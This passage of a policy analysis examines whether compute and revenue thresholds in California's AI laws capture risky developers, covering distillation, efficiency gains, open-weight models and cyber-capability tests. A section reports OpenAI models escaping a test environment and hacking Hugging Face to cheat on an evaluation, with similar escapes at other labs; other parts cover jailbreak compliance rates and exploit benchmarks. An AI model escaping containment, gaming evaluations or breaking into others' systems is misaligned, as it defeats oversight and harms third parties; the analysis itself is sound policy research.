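That is a four-thousandth of the European threshold, or about 1,700 hours on one H100, which would cost about $5,000 at the November 2026 price. DeepSeek had also spent about $10,000 on chip time to create the data. The large costs were for training the student's base model, which Alibaba had already done, and the teacher, which DeepSeek had already done.

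*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists the scores of three of the students:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Student with 14 billion parameters | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| Student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o's scores of 9.3 and 74.6. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics and coding, and that a small model learned more from R1's answers than from the reinforcement learning used on R1. A small model seldom solves a hard problem by chance, so reinforcement learning gives it few correct solutions to learn from, while a teacher model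 can supply thousands.

Other developers soon combined the two methods on small budgets. DeepScaleR started from the 1.5-billion-parameter student and used reinforcement learning to raise its AIME score from 28.9 to 43.1. Skywork-OR1-Math started from the 7-billion-parameter student and raised its score from 55.5 to 69.8, level with the student twice its size. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning but without R1's answers, scored only 43.3.

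Students do not acquire all of their teacher's capabilities. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86 per cent of R1's score on the easier test but only 36 per cent on the harder one, so simple benchmarks can make a student look closer to its teacher than it is. Three-quarters of the training samples were about mathematics or code, and students are unlikely to improve much at subjects the samples leave out. A few billion tokens are also too few to transfer the broad knowledge of a model trained on trillions.

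Safeguards are also easy to lose in distillation. If a developer collects only another model's useful answers, the training data will contain few refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have it grade answers for reinforcement learning. It also said that when it released a new model,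 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On 8 September, three US security agencies named those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy (SecureWorld, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

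China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, made a similar argument about the Alibaba case and saw the accusation as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

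Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and often legitimate, and that developers routinely distil their own models. The two sides disagree mainly about permission and about how much the Chinese models depend on American ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the second question. It also supports controls on exporting chips to China, and those controls look more effective if Chinese progress depends on copying. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how important distillation is to China's AI sector as a whole.

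Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that billions of tokens have been taken from American models since late 2024. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion could not have replaced its basic training. But the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 learned to reason from 4.3 billion. The alleged amounts are large enough to pass on valuable skills, such as planning and using software tools, to a model that is already strong. They are less convincing as an explanation of DeepSeek's success, since 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of samples used for the distilled models, and Anthropic's figures cover only Claude.

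According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, the founder of ByteDance, a large Chinese company, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is right, distillation saves time but is not essential for a well-funded developer, which has more alternatives than a small firm.

Distillation also leaves the student's developer dependent on the teacher. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection may slow companies that need a closed American teacher, but it would do little to stop a small developer from distilling R1 or another strong open-weight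 model, which it can run on its own chips without anyone watching.

### Better algorithms

Distillation needs a teacher that already has the capability. Gains in algorithmic efficiency make it cheaper to produce the capability in the first place.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, eleven times as many as V3's active parameters. Meta trained it on a similar number of tokens, so it took about eleven times as much compute. It scores 127.7 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, while the March 2025 version of V3 scores 136.5. However, one pair of models can't establish a trend, and the later V3 benefited from distillation.

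Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the trend from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models master them, so the researchers used the overlaps between them to place every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

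Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, chosen because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

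This estimate is very sensitive to *k* because *k* is in an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold saving, Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They excluded distilled models, so any savings from distillation would be additional.

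Earlier research found slower progress. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses studies that put the gain at about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), which matches the nine-month doubling mentioned above. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold from several studies.

The time until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute is:

years = log(10) ÷ log(annual gain)

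The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows how long it would be before a training run of V3's size could produce that capability.

| Annual gain | Until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Until 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 9-fold | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |
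| 60-fold | 7 months | 10 months |

At the sixfold rate, a developer in late 2028 could match a current 10^26 FLOP model with a training run costing about $8 million at today's prices. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to match that model would fall below Europe's threshold by mid-2029.

The calculation assumes that a small developer can use the same methods as the leaders. DeepSeek published most of its methods, but many companies keep theirs secret, so other developers may get the saving late. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for large and small training runs, but had too little data to test this. Their scale relies heavily on tests of mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a dangerous skill in biology could fall faster or more slowly.

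### More thinking after training

A model can also be made more capable after training by letting it write a longer chain of reasoning, or by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The second method raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent.

The compute involved is tiny by the standards of a threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so an answer of 32,768 tokens, the longest that DeepSeek allowed in its tests, takes R1:

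2 × (37 × 10^9) × 32,768 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 operations

R1 would have to write more than a billion answers of that length to use as much compute as V3's training. A compute threshold that counts only training leaves out the compute used to write answers, however many times the user asks.

Taking the most common answer works for problems with one correct result but is little help with an essay or an experimental plan. Extra thinking also doesn't give a model facts it never learned. Still, it can make a model more capable without raising its training cost, and the user of an open-weight model decides how much to spend on it. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. He adds that if a dangerous result required an enormous amount of inference, only the owners of large clusters could produce it.

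### How far behind are open-weight models?

R1 showed that a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus a little reinforcement learning, could come close to the frontier in January 2025. Open-weight models have remained fairly close since. Epoch AI's index makes it possible to measure the delay, by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as each open-weight one:

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | First closed model to score as high | Delay |
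|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 (December 2024) | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 141.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 5 months |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 | o3 (April 2025) | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 | o3 (April 2025) | 5 months |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | o3 (April 2025) | 7 months |

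All five models were less than a year behind, so they were near-frontier. The delays are approximate, because each score has a margin of error of a few points. The best open-weight score hardly changed in the second half of 2025, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the overall record to 154.0 in November. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model released in August 2025, scored 139.6, about level with the original R1.

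At least some of these models were well below the American threshold. Alibaba's model has 22 billion active parameters, as the "A22B" in its name indicates. Its pretraining would have needed 76 trillion tokens, five times as many as V3's, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 760 trillion to reach 10^26.

The gap seems to have narrowed again in 2026. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 were about equal, and slightly behind the best closed models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, K3 ranked first in front-end coding, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also tied with Sol in the general text ranking, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports.

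Such votes measure what people like in an answer, which is only loosely related to whether a model can finish a long, difficult task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on newer systems, and that Chinese companies have obtained restricted Nvidia chips through smugglers. Kratsios accused Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling American models to build K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model "pretty good" but thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

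Moonshot has not disclosed K3's training compute, but the model's design allows a rough estimate. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which perhaps 50 billion are active for each token. At that size, basic training passes the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 33 trillion tokens, about twice V3's total, and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP at 333 trillion, more than twenty times V3's total. K3 may therefore be above the European threshold. To pass the American one, Moonshot would have needed either an extraordinary amount of text or several times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for everything else. K3 tied with one of OpenAI's best models in July 2026, but it is most likely not a "frontier model" under California's law.

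## Cheap training runs and small companies

Moonshot probably built Kimi K3 with less compute than California's threshold, but that does not make Moonshot a small company. The published cost of a model usually covers only the last successful training run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to find out which design, data and settings work, and some of the larger attempts fail. The developer also pays researchers and engineers, and buys or rents chips that may sit idle between runs.

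Developing a model involves large costs beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several leading models, including GPT-4. It later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went on the final training runs of released models.

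The total cost of development limits who can reach a new capability first. A later developer pays closer to the cost of the training run alone if the first developers have published their methods or some of their staff have changed jobs. It still needs its own experiments, because published methods leave out many details.

### DeepSeek's resources

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 excludes earlier research and test runs. It is also based on rental prices for the chips, although the company used its own cluster. Training used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Buying that many at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure, not including servers, networking or electricity.

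DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. High-Flyer's co-founder, Liang Wenfeng, started DeepSeek as an offshoot in 2023. The fund had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China, so DeepSeek began with far more computing power than an ordinary startup.

In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. It put the purchase price of their servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the reported cost of V3, and the cost of operating them at another $944 million. These are outside estimates, and they cover more than V3, since servers last for years and the companies used them for many models and for High-Flyer's trading.

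DeepSeek's revenue at the time was well below California's threshold. In March 2025 the company calculated that it would earn $562,027 a day, or about $205 million a year, if it charged R1's full price for every token it served. It said its actual revenue was much lower because it gave away access through its website and app and offered discounts.

However, SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates, and Liang controls both DeepSeek and High-Flyer. According to press reports in early 2025, High-Flyer managed about $8 billion. If it charges investors 1 per cent a year plus 20 per cent of profits, which are common terms for such funds, the annual charge would bring in $80 million. The fund would have to return about 26 per cent to earn another $420 million and reach the $500 million threshold. DeepSeek's status as a "large" developer could therefore change from year to year with the Chinese stock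 market, even if its models stayed the same.

DeepSeek's size depends heavily on the test:

| Size test | Threshold | DeepSeek around early 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (SB 53) | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 | Far below |
| Cost of the training run (SB 1047) | $100 million | $5.6 million | Far below |
| Revenue, DeepSeek alone | $500 million | Less than $205 million | Below |
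| Revenue with affiliates (SB 53) | $500 million | Depends on High-Flyer's returns | Unclear |
| Yearly spending on AI research | $1 billion | Perhaps $640 million on computing, plus salaries | Probably below |

The last row spreads SemiAnalysis's two figures over four years and uses a threshold proposed by two legal scholars, discussed below. DeepSeek falls below most of these thresholds, but it can spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on computing, unlike the struggling startups that legislators wanted to protect. DeepSeek is good evidence that a near-frontier model's final training run can be cheap, but not that a company with $6 million could have produced such a model from scratch.

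### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

A large developer can also train models below the threshold. Anthropic did so with most of its 2026 Claude models, including some at the frontier. According to Kaplan's disclosure of 4 December, quoted by backslashN, many used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

Kaplan gave no totals for individual models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one trained with 10^25 would both fit the description, although the first would cost about $185 million at late November's chip prices and the second about $20 million. The description also covers only "most" models without identifying the exceptions, which could be the models of greatest concern.

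Earlier evidence suggested that Claude models were cheaper to train than people assumed. In a 2025 note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some probably are, but most of its 2026 models still did not reach the American threshold.

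Vladimir Nesov's candidates for models above the threshold are Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, and probably Opus 5.5. He places Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, below it. The disclosure also led him to cut his estimate of the compute behind the Opus 4 models by about half, to what roughly 25,000 H100 chips could provide. These are guesses based on prices, chip speeds and published charts, but the revision shows that even a well-informed outsider's estimate can be far off.

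backslashN took the news as a serious problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would have made advances in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

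Nesov was less alarmed, because the relevant compute is the amount needed for the most dangerous capabilities, which may appear only in the largest models. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods Anthropic developed afterwards are three times as efficient. A developer with those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5. A small company would also have to discover or obtain the methods, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence against assuming that models below 10^26 FLOP are behind the frontier, but only weak evidence that small companies can build frontier models.

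It also makes Anthropic's status under SB 53 depend on a few models. If Mythos and Fable are above the threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer because of them. A competitor with the same revenue and staff would have no duties under the law if it built nothing beyond the level of Anthropic's smaller models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

One response is to decide who is covered by looking at the company instead of the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law apply to large AI companies and cover their risky activities as a whole. Their sample text defines a covered developer as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current year. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and legislators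 could count spending on compute instead.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that compute had already become a poor guide to capability. In September 2024, about two weeks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether dozens of small models working together are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

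Compute is also becoming harder to count. A legislator would have to decide whether to include:

- the compute used to generate artificial training data
- the part of a run that a developer repeats after a failure
- experimental training that made the model no better
- all the compute used to run a model, if it keeps learning after release

Automated research raises another problem, because a covered model could discover a more efficient design that its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A legislator could treat the new model as covered because of its origin, but would then have to decide how much human help would make it exempt, and whether a model built from the new model's own discoveries would also be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but that different states would answer them differently and companies would look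 for the most convenient answer.

Their strongest argument, which does not depend on compute, is that some risks come from how a company behaves, such as failing to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, overlooking a saboteur on its staff or using a model carelessly before release. A law that covers only finished models would miss these risks. They compare AI companies to banks, where a bad decision on any day can make a previously safe product dangerous, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products stay the same after they leave the factory. A law that regulated the companies themselves could require disclosures at regular intervals and before major decisions, without having to define when a modified model counts as new.

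A spending threshold also exempts small firms and changes more slowly than the technology. A company could try to avoid it by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that it would be easy to spot in an industry with so few leading companies.

Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office. He has since moved to OpenAI, according to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026). His proposal would exempt many of OpenAI's smaller competitors but not OpenAI itself, which spends far more than $1 billion a year.

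#### The startup with money but no revenue

Critics often object that regulating by company size would let a well-funded startup with little revenue escape. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had customers, California would impose only its lighter duties.

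Elon Musk's xAI came close to being a real example of a frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company expected about $500 million in revenue that year, right at California's threshold, while using up about $1 billion a month. By October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, outside analysts thought xAI had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its merger with the social network X kept it clearly on the "large" side, because X's revenue would count as well.

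This objection works well against revenue tests but is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which measures spending. Their sample definition would easily have covered xAI. It would miss a startup that spent $900 million a year on research, but that company would at least have to limit its spending to stay exempt.

California could adopt a similar measure when it reviews its definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change them. Under the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, its recommendations should ensure that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers, and research spending measures resources better than sales do. But the department must also favour simple tests that outsiders can check, and private companies seldom publish their research budgets. It must also keep "frontier developer" aimed at companies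 at the frontier, so the review is unlikely to extend coverage to small companies behind it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they "do not have any very good answer" to the harder problem of what to do if models well behind the frontier become capable of helping many people make weapons. They think another set of company rules might work if only a few firms built such models, but they doubt the number would stay small for long. Restrictions on owning or using the models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international agreement. They most clearly endorse heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

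### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

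None of this triggered SB 53's reporting duty. California's position was that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. "Threshold" could refer to the amount of compute or to the amount of harm, but the statute points strongly to harm. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

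- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

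The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries. Under SB 53, an event is "catastrophic" only if it is on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the models got around OpenAI's controls, but escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception. A regulator would also have to find that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

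The reporting duty has no revenue test, so a company's size does not exempt it. The Carnegie Endowment listed OpenAI among the few developers with models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also treats OpenAI as covered. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had promised to publish, including on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

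The compute used for the two escaped models could still have been a second reason, because the statute's clauses on loss of control and deception apply only to frontier models. But even if both models were far above the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably not have had to report a break-in that injured nobody. Lowering the threshold or removing the revenue test would not have changed that.

#### OpenAI's request and California's response

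OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under these changes, a developer's duty would begin when a model behaves dangerously rather than when it causes injury, and would apply before the model is released.

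One expert Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed suspected that the request might also help OpenAI stay ahead, because smaller competitors would struggle to afford the same protections. OpenAI says its own new controls are costly and slow to build. Whether this would hurt small firms depends on whom the amendment covers. If it applies only to large developers, the current revenue test would exempt many small firms.

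State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead. Its rules on safeguards and shutdown might have dealt with the incident better. But its threshold was $100 million in training costs, so it would have imposed stricter duties without covering more small developers.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on independent checks, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had already subpoenaed OpenAI, sued the company on 16 November. He argues that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A state can therefore sue a developer over an incident the developer had no duty to report, but only after the damage is done and only if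 the state learns of it.

The Governor of California published the recommendations two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include more incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and a power to order an immediate shutdown. The added reporting fits the view that the definition of an incident had been too narrow.

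For small developers, the most important recommendation is that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, this would end the size-based exemption. But the same announcement refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", so the standards may be meant only for companies that build those. Newsom would need the legislature to make them law.

The incident fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument well. The danger arose inside a large company before release, from the way it ran its tests, so a law about finished models would have applied too late. The incident gives little support to the claim that small developers build dangerous models, because the developers involved were among the largest in the world.

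### Real developers in the four cases

The empty table from the start can now be filled in. In it, "large" means revenue above California's $500 million threshold, and "above" means more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

| | Model above the compute threshold | Model below the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Large developer** | OpenAI; xAI, now part of SpaceX; probably Anthropic, for Mythos and Fable | Anthropic, for most of its 2026 models; Meta, for Llama 3.1-405B; Alibaba, for Qwen3-235B |
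| **Small developer** | No clear example | Z.ai; MiniMax; DeepSeek, if High-Flyer's revenue does not count |

Few companies belong in the top left, but they are the ones legislators had in mind. Many belong in the top right, including developers of some of the most capable models in the world. The state laws don't cover these models only because of the compute threshold. A rule based on company size would cover them, and Anthropic's proposed lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover those trained with more compute than that.

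The bottom left, which covers companies with little revenue that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP, is nearly empty. A run of that size costs about $200 million, not counting research, and companies that can afford one usually have substantial revenue or a rich owner. California's revenue test makes a difference only for companies in this group, so legislators raised it to protect a kind of company that is very rare for now.

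The bottom right contains nearly every AI startup, most of which build nothing close to the frontier. The few that do have more money to spend than their sales bring in. One is Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index of cyber capabilities in October 2026, six to seven months behind the closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. For 2024, the company's stock-market prospectus reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) and research spending of 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million). Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 191 million yuan, still far below California's revenue threshold.

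Z.ai's models are also below the compute threshold. The company reported training GLM-5, its early 2026 model, on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters, which comes to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.3 would have needed nearly fifteen times that much compute to count as a frontier model in California.

MiniMax's finances are similar. It had $30.5 million in revenue in 2024 and spent $189 million on research. Both companies count as small because they sell little, but neither is short of money or staff.

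The third premise therefore holds for near-frontier models, but mostly because of large developers and a few well-funded companies with low revenue. Firms with only a few million dollars have so far come close to the frontier mainly in narrow subjects such as mathematics, by adapting a model that someone else paid to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold would cover Anthropic's smaller models but neither Z.ai nor MiniMax at their reported spending. To cover MiniMax, legislators would have to lower the threshold to less than $200 million, which would also cover other companies whose models are far from the frontier.

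## How dangerous the uncovered models are

Z.ai's models use too little compute for any American law on frontier AI to cover them, yet in September 2026 the US government judged its GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. This makes the company a useful test of the fourth premise, that uncovered models add danger which legal duties would have reduced. It is harder to show that duties would have reduced the danger when the developer is Chinese and gives its models away.

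### Hacking

Most of the public evidence comes from government tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Chinese models they have tested most likely all took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

DeepSeek's models were well behind the best American model when CAISI first evaluated them in September 2025. CAISI compared three of them with four American models on 19 tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The best American model won almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and hacking. But DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8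 per cent for the American models. One DeepSeek model helped with every hacking or online scam that CAISI asked about, according to Just Security. So in 2025 almost anyone could misuse the uncovered models, but they were less useful for it because they were less capable.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

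chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

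CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before seeing any results and kept some of them private. V4 solved about 32 per cent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

Chinese developers' models then improved quickly at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. The ExploitBench benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far its attacks get. The top score is for "arbitrary code execution", which means the attacker can run any code on the target.

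The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum. CAISI's figures come mainly from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and the joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3. The figures from Japan's AI Safety Institute and CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Model | Weights | CAISI | Japan's institute |
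|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 21 | 21 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 32 | |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Open | 61 | 52 |

Small differences in the table mean little. CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 counts the best of three attempts at each flaw, while Japan's institute generally allowed one attempt. A second CAISI test of GLM-5.2 gave a score of 24 per cent. But GLM-5.3 is far ahead of GLM-5.2, which it replaced after two months. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious stage on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

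Japan's institute nearly missed the improvement because GLM-5.3 scored only 4 per cent in its first run. The score was low because the model never submitted code for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. When the institute changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, the score rose to 52 per cent. A low score may therefore reflect a badly configured test, and an attacker can keep trying other settings.

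High scores may also overstate the danger, because the benchmark runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser, and GLM-5.3 may have seen discussions of these known flaws in training. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test closer to a real attack. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

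Open-weight models are weaker at long attacks. The British institute built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average and Kimi K3 to step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The British network has no defenders watching for intruders, so Kimi K3's success there shows only that it can attack small, poorly protected companies.

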